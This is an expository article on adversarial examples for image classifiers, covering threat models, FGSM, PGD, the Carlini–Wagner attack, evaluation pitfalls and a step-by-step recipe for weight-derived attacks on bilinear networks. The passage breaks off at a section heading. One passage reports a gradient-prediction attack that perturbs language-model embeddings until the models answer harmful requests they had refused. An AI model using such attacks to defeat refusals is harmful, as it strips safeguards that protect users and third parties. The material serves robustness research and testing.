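# Adversarial examples: attacks computed from weights, attacks computed from gradients, and how to test defences

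## What an adversarial example is and what to fix before making one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly. An attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence. Most attackers use calculus to find these changes. They compute how the network's output responds to each pixel value, then move every pixel in the direction that makes an error more likely. For some networks, they can instead calculate the changes from the trained weights using algebra, without using the photograph.

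### The classifier and its gradients

An image classifier is a function f from one list of numbers to another. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the input x has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), usually scaled from 0 to 1. The output has ten scores called logits, one per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. One logit minus another is a margin, and the decision between those two classes flips when the margin changes sign. The network repeatedly multiplies by matrices of numbers, its weights, and applies a simple non-linear function after each multiplication. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

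Training a network and attacking it both start from a loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, training adjusts the weights to make the loss small, while an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which has one entry per weight. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Below, "the gradient" means the gradient with respect to the input. A gradient attack computes it and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, whereas a weight-derived attack never runs the network on an image.

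An attacker also needs a norm, which measures how big a change is. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) also lists the L0 norm, which counts how many pixels differ.

The choice between the L2 and L-infinity norms matters because robustness under one is weak evidence of robustness under the other. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an attacker to change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount. The resulting change has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5 that researchers commonly set for the same images. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to change a single value by half its range, which the L-infinity limit rules out.

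### The definition, and the two accuracies

Take an input x with true class y, a norm, and a perturbation budget ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε  and  argmax f(x′) ≠ y,

where argmax picks out the class with the largest logit, the pixel values of x′ stay in their valid range, and the true class of x′ is still y. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give essentially this definition.

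An adversarial perturbation must leave the image's true class unchanged. Without this condition, attacks would be trivial. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an attacker could use a perturbation large enough to destroy the image's content and claim the resulting error as a success. Almost nobody checks the condition image by image; researchers instead choose a small ε and assume that the class stays the same.

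Some attacks fix a wrong class and search for the smallest change that makes the model predict it, so the size of the change is the result instead of a constraint. Minimum distances and error rates at a fixed budget are both useful, but they are hard to compare directly.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, note that computing this exactly is NP-hard for norm budgets even when the network has a single layer, so in practice nobody computes it. Testers run an attack and count the survivors. That count is an upper bound, because a better attack might have broken some of them. (A certificate, a proof that no perturbation of a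 given size can change the prediction, gives a lower bound.)

The top entry in Croce and colleagues' printed CIFAR-10 ranking had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, their standard set of four attacks. Adding one more attack lowered the robust accuracy only slightly, to 66.56%. But measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak or badly tuned attack can make it far too high, so the figure is meaningful only when reported with the attack and the budget.

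### What to fix before any attack or test

In security research, a threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because the critic does not know which attacks count. For image classifiers, the threat model consists of the data, the norm, the budget, the goal and the attacker's knowledge.

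Fixing the data means choosing the dataset, the test images, and which of those images to count. Papers differ on whether an image the network already misclassifies can yield an adversarial example. Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 45%. The attack then succeeded on 50% of the images the network had classified correctly, while the error rate under attack over all images is 55%. Either figure might appear in an abstract as "the success rate".

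A budget must be read together with its norm and the scale of the pixel values. A budget of 8/255 assumes values between 0 and 1, and equals eight steps on the 256-level scale that digital images use to store brightness. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and ImageNet at 4/255 are the most common settings, but some papers use others. *VoteAlign* (2026), on detecting attacks against the image classifier CLIP, uses 3/255. Older papers need more care, because some of them measured the budget after rescaling the images, so their numbers are not directly comparable with these.

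These budgets are conventions, and critics dispute both their size and their use of norms. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors spot the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on such small images do not generalise to larger ones. Another objection is that a norm poorly reflects what people see. Carlini and colleagues grant that norm budgets match real threats badly, but defend them because a network that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail broader ones. That seems right, but a network that passes the narrow test may still fail broader ones.

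The goal is either untargeted (any wrong class will do) or targeted (the network must output one particular wrong class). Targeted attacks are harder, so a failed targeted attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed untargeted one.

The last thing to fix is what the attacker knows. An attacker may have the weights, may only be able to submit images and read the outputs, or may have neither and have to build the attack on another network in the hope that it transfers. Researchers call the first case white-box and the other two black-box, but definitions of white-box vary. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes knowledge of the training data, and puts an attacker who has the parameters but not the data in an intermediate "gray-box" class. Carlini and colleagues require only complete knowledge of the model and its parameters. The difference matters for weight-derived attacks,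 which are appealing because they need the weights but no data. It is safer to list what the attacker has than to rely on the label.

The same applies to a defence outside the classifier. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the white-box attacker knows the defence mechanism as well as the parameters and gradients. In *VoteAlign*, the attacker has full access to the classifier but optimises only for misclassification, and the detectors score the images afterwards. Both papers use the term "white-box", but only the first has an attacker who could target the defence. Carlini and colleagues regard a test against an attacker who ignores the defence as a bare minimum.

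### How researchers found them

People were fooling classifiers before neural networks became standard in image recognition. Serban and colleagues trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and others got spam past linear filters by editing the messages. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade several kinds of classifier, including neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013).

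Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that the change could be surprisingly small. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. They also trained two small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with test errors of about 1.6%. An average change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced each network's accuracy to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either.

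Szegedy and colleagues found that a linear classifier, with no hidden layers, failed at about the same size of change (0.062) as the deeper networks did. This hints at a simpler explanation than the one they suspected, which was that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets of the input space, each extremely improbable but so densely scattered that one lies near almost any image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. A linear model with weights w computes a score w·x, so adding a change η to the input adds w·η to the score. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the η that increases the score most has entries of size ε with the same signs as the weights. The score then grows by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n inputs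 with an average absolute weight of m. The L-infinity norm of η stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the change in the score grows in proportion to n. Images have thousands of inputs, so even a small ε can change the score a lot.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each weight is either 0.05 or -0.05, and a positive score means "cat". An image scores 3. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1, and every input can change by that much in either direction without leaving its valid range.

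The best change subtracts 0.1 from each input with a positive weight and adds 0.1 to each input with a negative weight. Each input's change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so a thousand of them lower it by 5, from 3 to −2. Changing each input by 0.06 would be enough to bring the score to zero.

If the attacker instead chooses the signs by coin toss, each input still moves the score by 0.005, but about half push it up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The typical net movement is 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. Flipping the decision would require a net movement 19 standard deviations from the average. With four times as many inputs of the same kind, the best change would move the score four times as far, while a random change would typically move it only twice as far.

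This is why testing with random noise reveals little about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn, in general terms, that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion trials.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran this example as a real experiment. They trained logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. Then they used the signs of its weights as a fixed pattern and shifted every pixel by 0.25, adding the pattern to images of one digit and subtracting it from images of the other. The error rate rose to 99%.

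### Where the two kinds of attack part

In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector w, which is the same for every image. An attacker who computes the gradient therefore finds the same perturbation as one who only inspects the weights, and it is the best one available.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the argument applies to them. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits of one MNIST image along the direction given by the signs of the gradient. They found that the logits changed slope only at intervals and that the wrong answer was stable over a wide stretch, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural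 Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions, and that the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. It concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

The strict version of the assumption, that both images share one linear piece, looks refuted. A weaker version is still tenable, because a path can cross many boundaries between pieces while the slope along it stays harmful. Linearity is enough to produce adversarial examples, but it is less clear whether it is the main reason deep networks have them.

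In a ReLU network, the gradient changes from one image to the next because each image switches a different set of units to zero and so removes different weights from the calculation. The same is true of a quadratic score xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix made from the weights. Its gradient is 2Qx, which depends on x as well as the weights. Replacing x with −x reverses the gradient, so the direction that did the most damage to first order becomes the one that helps the most. An attacker who has only the weights must choose a perturbation before seeing the image. How much this weakens the attack depends on how much the gradient's direction changes between images.

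## Computing an attack from the gradient

To attack an image, the attacker picks a loss and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker then changes the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the perturbation budget if necessary, and repeats from the new image. Backpropagation computes the gradient, as in training. A forward pass computes the logits, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers to the pixels. Each step therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of pixels.

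The usual loss is cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the loss is −log p_y, where y is the true class. An untargeted attack raises this loss, while a targeted attack lowers the loss computed with a chosen wrong class in place of y.

### One step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

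x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss, and the sign function replaces each of its entries with +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel value with a non-zero derivative therefore moves by the full budget ε, as in the best L-infinity attack on a linear model. Under an L2 limit, the best move for a linear loss is the gradient scaled to length ε.

A single step is often enough to fool an undefended network. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got an error rate of 99.9% on a shallow classifier and 89.4% on a deeper one. A single step is much less effective when the attacker needs a particular wrong class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked an ImageNet classifier with randomly chosen target classes. FGSM, which takes one step, produced the target class for 2% of the images, even when they searched over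 the step length, while taking many small steps produced it for 99%.

### Many steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The projection Π moves a point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, it clips each value to within ε of the original, and implementations also clip to the valid pixel range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues start the attack from a random point inside the budget and may restart it from others (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017). An image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

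Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values (0.5, 0.5), and the attack starts from the image itself with a budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.08. If the signs of the gradient are (+, −), the first step goes to (0.58, 0.42), which is within the budget. If the signs are the same there, the second step goes to (0.66, 0.34), and the projection clips this to (0.60, 0.40).

FGSM would have reached that point in one step. Recomputing the gradient helps only if a sign changes between steps. If the second sign had turned positive at (0.58, 0.42), the next step would have gone to (0.66, 0.50), which clips to (0.60, 0.50), a point FGSM cannot reach from the original signs.

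In practice, recomputing the gradient at each step strengthens the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A tester who stopped at FGSM would have overstated this network's robustness by at least ten points.

Restarts also strengthen the attack, but they take a lot of computation. On a similarly trained MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, going from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. Running the 40-step attack from 20 random starts lowered it to 90.4%, but took eight times as much computation as the single 100-step run. Running 100 steps from each of 20 random starts lowered it to 89.3%.

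The number of steps multiplied by their size must at least equal the budget, or the attack cannot get from the original image to the edge of the allowed range. From a random start, a pixel may have to cross the whole range, which is twice the budget. The 40 steps on MNIST had size 0.01, so they could move a pixel by at most 0.4 in a range of 0.6, which may partly explain why 100 steps did better.

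Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find points with much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. Later measurements suggest that withstanding PGD is not reliable evidence of this, at least when PGD uses a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss.

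### When the loss goes flat

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. Among the versions with a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, the one that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Their Auto-PGD adapts the step size, starting at twice the budget. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. This lowered the average only to 54.00%. Keeping the fixed step and replacing cross-entropy with a difference of logits lowered it to 50.42%, so on these networks changing the loss helped the attack more than adapting the step size.

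The weakness of cross-entropy is visible in its gradient:

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ.

If the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is close to 0. In exact arithmetic this would not affect FGSM or PGD, which use only the signs, but computers round small numbers. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show when an exponential rounds to zero. A class contributes nothing to the gradient when its logit trails the largest by more than about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 17 in 16-bit. If this happens to every wrong class, the gradient is zero and the attack's step leaves the input unchanged. Rounding can corrupt the signs even before the gradient reaches zero.

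Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its decisions but can make it look robust to this attack. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. For the same defence, Yu and colleagues reported an accuracy of 81.3% on clean images, 79.1% under cross-entropy PGD and 40.1% under PGD with a rescaled loss. This is an example of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

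An early defence called defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had already failed because of this problem. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the defence blocked existing attacks by making the inputs to the softmax large. Carlini and Wagner shrank those inputs, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and got the network to assign the wrong class they had chosen to 96.4% of MNIST images.

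The simplest remedy is to skip the softmax and raise the largest wrong logit minus the true one. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio divides this margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. The ratio needs at least three classes. On individual networks, the plain margin did up to 21 points worse than the ratio and never more than 5 points better. Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the current gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when they differentiate. They also derive a factor for scaling the result, but it gained little over a factor of 1.

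### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Unlike FGSM and PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen error. Its L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1),

over the free variable w. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel of x′ lies between 0 and 1 and the attack needs no clipping. The second term measures how far the image is from the target class t:

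f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

This is positive while some other class scores higher than t, and stops falling once t's score exceeds every other class's by κ. Setting κ to zero gives an image just past the decision boundary. A larger κ gives a more confident error but requires a bigger change to the image.

The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the attack never reaches the target, and if it is too large, the change is larger than necessary. When comparing different losses, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search for c, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each round, although 1,000 steps were usually nearly as good. The attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than the earlier attacks they tested.

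Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses in place of f. With random targets on MNIST, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average L2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit margin above. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but in their results three losses computed from probabilities succeeded on only about half of the images. Their explanation is that a probability hardly changes near the original image but changes very sharply near the boundary, so no single c suits both. They measured an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ at the start and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example.

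The choice of target class can change the result as much as the choice of loss. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 0.17 for the easiest wrong class, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. A reported minimum distance therefore means little without the rule used to choose the target.

### Ordinary mistakes

Wrong pixel scaling is easy to miss because the code still runs. Mądry and colleagues write their budget as 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. If a tester enters 8/255 into code that expects the larger scale, the attack can change each pixel by only about a thirtieth of one brightness level, and almost any network will look robust. Entering 8 into code that expects values from 0 to 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image.

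Many networks also standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 to the standardised values is a change of only 2/255 to the pixels. It is safer to treat standardisation as the network's first layer and apply the budget to the raw pixels.

Testing a defence with too few gradient steps can produce impossible results. Mądry and colleagues point to a paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with single-step FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier could have kept that accuracy against a competent attack.

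A saturated loss can make gradient entries exactly zero, so counting these zeros helps show whether a failed attack can be trusted. Treating pixels as continuous can also cause errors, because image files store whole brightness levels and rounding to them can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner count successes after rounding, and when rounding undoes an attack, they repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

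The attack software can also be flawed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under a common limit on forward and backward passes. Implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the code of some attacks. Many implementations returned the last point they reached instead of the best one, which discards successes the attack had already found. The benchmark counts passes because attacks differ in how many they make per step, so 100 steps can take very different amounts of computation.

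### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

The backward pass accounts for much of the computation in an attack. In May 2026, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues proposed skipping it in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They record the network's hidden state (the values at an intermediate layer) and the true gradient on a set of training examples, then fit a linear regression that predicts the gradient from the hidden state. To attack a new input, they run the network forward only as far as that layer, predict the gradient and take an FGSM step. They prove that a linear predictor is the best available, but only for an idealised, infinitely wide network in the neural tangent kernel regime.

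The tests covered three language models and no image classifiers. The attack changes the embeddings, the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, until the model answers a harmful request that it had refused. On one model, successful attacks per second rose 532%, from 0.65 to 4.11. This gain came from making many more attempts, because the share of prompts on which the attack succeeded fell from 12.6% to 6.8%.

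An attack that uses the predicted gradient loses more strength as the number of steps grows. With ten PGD steps on the same model, the true gradient succeeded on 35.6% of prompts and the predicted one on 3.9%. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the prediction errors compound. Fitting the predictor also takes time, and in one configuration the method saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked examples. A new model or a different kind of prompt may require a new fit. The method could suit someone who needs many adversarial examples, for instance as training data, but it does not suit a test of robustness, which needs the strongest attack available.

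### Why a short step can be enough

For networks with random weights, there is a proof that one short gradient step changes the decision. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x),

where x has d values, the sum runs over k hidden units, and ψ is a non-linear function such as the ReLU. They draw each weight vector w_ℓ at random with a length of about 1, and choose each a_ℓ as +1 or −1 by coin toss. The input has length √d, and the sign of f gives the class.

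The output f(x) is about 1 in size, because it is a sum of k terms with random signs, divided by √k. The gradient also has length about 1. If ψ is smooth, moving a distance of 1 changes the gradient by only about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so near x the network is almost linear, with a slope of about 1. A step of length about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that moves the output towards zero, is therefore enough to change the output's sign. That step is about 1/√d of the input's length. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, this is about 0.26%.

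The theorem for smooth functions holds for any width less than exponential in d. For the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, Bubeck and colleagues require a width somewhat larger than d, again with an upper limit. In their simulations with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped all 10,000 samples once d and the width k were above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way at larger sizes.

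In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved the result for deeper networks. The relative step is still proportional to 1/√d, but the constant in their bound grows exponentially with depth. They also showed that some limit on depth is necessary, because the output of a very deep random network can be so close to constant that changing the input doesn't flip the decision. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of functions ψ. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas the earlier proofs showed this for every direction around x.

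These theorems describe networks before training. Training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Adversarial training can find weights that often withstand one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, still classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that some trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable, but it assumes at most about √d training examples. That is about 388 for 224 by 224 colour images, far fewer than anyone uses in practice.

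The scale the theorems predict is nevertheless close to what Carlini and Wagner measured on a trained network. Their ImageNet classifier took 268,203 input values, and the smallest untargeted changes they found had an average L2 length of 0.32. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5, the image has an L2 length of about 259, so the change is about 0.12% of it, compared with the predicted scale of 1/√d, or 0.19%. The theorems don't determine the constant precisely, so the two figures agree only in order of magnitude.

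Bubeck and colleagues add that, for the ReLU, their proof also works with a step along Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ. The gradient at a given input is proportional to the same sum, restricted to the units that are active there. About half the units are active, so the full sum points roughly 45 degrees away from the gradient, and a step along it must be about 1.4 times as long. The full sum doesn't depend on the input, so an attacker can compute it from the weights before seeing any input, and then needs only the sign of the output to choose which way to step.

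## Computing an attack from the weights alone

The fixed direction in Bubeck and colleagues' proof, Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ, works because the weights are random. To attack a trained network without running it, an attacker has to work out from the weights how each pixel affects each class. This is easy if the network contains no non-linear functions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W_e, which compresses it into a few dimensions, and then by a second matrix with one row w_c for each class c. The margin of class k over class j is

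z_k − z_j = (w_k − w_j) · W_e x.

Under an L2 limit, the change that raises this margin most is proportional to W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). This change is the same for every input, as in any linear model.

This network has fewer dimensions than classes, so its class vectors must overlap, which researchers call superposition. As a result, the best change also alters inputs that are evidence for neither j nor k, in proportion to how much their class vectors overlap with w_k − w_j. Stevinson and colleagues also attacked vision transformers, which are not linear, but computed those attacks with PGD.

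### Why ordinary layers resist

The image determines which units in a ReLU layer are active, so the matrix from pixels to logits can change with each image. A layer of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. An attacker can compute the matrix for any given pattern from the weights, but can't tell from the weights alone which pattern the next image will produce.

Smooth activation functions have no such on-off patterns, but they are no easier to analyse. The power series of a function such as GELU contains products of two inputs, three inputs, four inputs and so on. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) points out that the function also acts on each hidden unit separately, so an analyst can't recombine the units into more convenient directions and then treat those directions as units. A survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), notes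 that one can still stack the weights of such a layer into a three-dimensional array, but the array doesn't describe what the layer computes.

### A bilinear layer as a quadratic form

A bilinear layer applies two matrices, W and V, to the same input and multiplies the results entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

It is a simplified gated linear unit, a kind of layer common in language models, in which one of the two factors first passes through an activation function. Without that function, every entry of the output is a product of two dot products. If W_a and V_a are the a-th rows of the two matrices,

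g_a(x) = (W_a · x)(V_a · x) = xᵀ(W_aᵀV_a)x.

The last layer of the classifier adds up these entries, with weights u_a, to get the logit of a chosen class. That logit is therefore

z(x) = Σ_a u_a g_a(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_a u_a W_aᵀV_a.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call Q an interaction matrix because its entry Q_ij is the coefficient of the product xᵢxⱼ in the logit. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are equal, only the sum Q_ij + Q_ji affects the logit. Replacing Q with its symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), therefore changes no output.

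A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ, which can all have length 1. In terms of these,

Q = Σᵢ λᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ and z(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)².

For example, if a layer has a single unit that computes x₁x₂, the symmetric part of its interaction matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ in the other two entries. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The first squared term raises the output and the second lowers it.

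The effect of a change still depends on the image, as it does in a ReLU network. But here one fixed matrix per class describes that dependence for all images, and the attacker can compute the matrix from the weights.

Usually only a few of the eigenvectors matter. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that in MNIST networks with 300 hidden dimensions, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Plotted as images, the most important eigenvectors often look like a digit or part of one. For the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues found that the two largest positive eigenvalues belong to eigenvectors that detect the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions.

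They also tried the method on a puzzle whose answer was known. They trained a bilinear network to label an image "True" if it resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture's negative, and "False" otherwise. They then decomposed the difference between the network's two logits. One eigenvalue was large and positive, the rest were close to zero, and the top eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. Someone with only the weights could therefore have recovered the picture. They could not do this for the puzzle's original network, which was not bilinear.

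That network needed biases, which are constants added to Wx and Vx before the two are multiplied. To include them in the algebra, the analyst can append a 1 to every input and treat the biases as an extra column of weights. Multiplying out then gives a quadratic part, a linear part and a constant. An attacker can't change the appended 1, so any perturbation must be zero in that position. The MNIST networks that Pearce and colleagues attacked had no biases.

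### From eigenvectors to a mask

Suppose an attacker wants images to be classified as a 3. Adding the top positive eigenvector for 3 to an image should raise the logit for 3, but it has two drawbacks. The eigenvector looks like a 3, so adding enough of it amounts to drawing a 3 on the image, which may change the true class. It may also overlap with eigenvectors for other digits and raise their logits too. Pearce and colleagues therefore use a pattern that activates one eigenvector and leaves the others in a chosen set alone. They call it an adversarial mask. With the details filled in, the recipe is:

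1. Form Q for the target class from the weights and take its symmetric part.
2. Compute the eigenvectors and keep the ten with the largest positive eigenvalues.
3. Turn each one into a pattern of pixels. These networks first multiply the image by an embedding matrix E, so an eigenvector v responds to the pixel pattern Eᵀv.
4. Make the ten patterns the columns of a matrix A and compute its pseudoinverse, A⁺ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.
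5. Take the row of A⁺ that belongs to the chosen eigenvector, scale it, and add it to every image.

The paper doesn't state whether the ten eigenvectors all belong to one digit or when the embedding is applied, and both affect whether the pseudoinverse is useful. The eigenvectors of a single symmetric matrix are already perpendicular, so if all ten come from one digit and the attacker skips the third step, the pseudoinverse returns them unchanged. It helps only if the eigenvectors come from several digits or the embedding has made the pixel patterns overlap. The paper gives overlap across digits as the reason for using the pseudoinverse, which suggests that the ten come from several digits.

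An example with two pixels shows what the pseudoinverse does. Let the patterns be v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a dot product of 0.6. Adding v₁ to an image raises its dot product with v₁ by 1, but also raises its dot product with v₂ by 0.6. The rows of the pseudoinverse are

m₁ = (1, −0.75) and m₂ = (0, 1.25).

The dot product of m₁ with v₁ is 1, and with v₂ it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The dot product of m₂ with v₁ is 0, and with v₂ it is 1. Each mask activates only its own vector but doesn't look like that vector. For example, v₁ doesn't change the second pixel, while m₁ darkens it by three-quarters as much as it brightens the first.

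Each mask has length 1.25, compared with 1 for the vectors, so getting the same activation takes a 25% larger change. No shorter change would raise one dot product by 1 and leave the other unchanged. The required length grows as the vectors become more alike, and would be about 2.3 if their dot product were 0.9.

Clipping can undo the separation. Most of an MNIST image is black background, where the pixels are already zero and can't go lower. If the second pixel in the example is black, clipping turns m₁ into (1, 0), which activates v₂ by 0.6 again. An attacker should check the mask's effect after clipping, on typical images if any are available.

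A mask can also fail because the activation is a square. If an image has dot product a with the chosen eigenvector and the mask adds s to it, the contribution to the logit changes from λa² to λ(a + s)², a rise of λ(2as + s²). If λ = 2 and s = 1, the contribution rises from 0.5 to 4.5 for an image with a = 0.5, but stays at 0.5 for one with a = −0.5. Halving the mask would reduce the second image's contribution to zero. With a positive eigenvalue, a large enough mask always raises this term, but a small one generally raises it only on images where a already has the same sign as s. Reversing the sign of a small mask raises the term on the other images but lowers it on these.

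The recipe controls only the ten eigenvectors in the set, while a network with 512 hidden dimensions can have 512 for each digit. It also targets a single logit, although the prediction depends on margins, the differences between logits. An attacker who knows the true class could use the weights u_target − u_true in the first step to get the interaction matrix of the margin between the two classes. The mask would then be designed for images of one class instead of for every image.

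### The MNIST experiment

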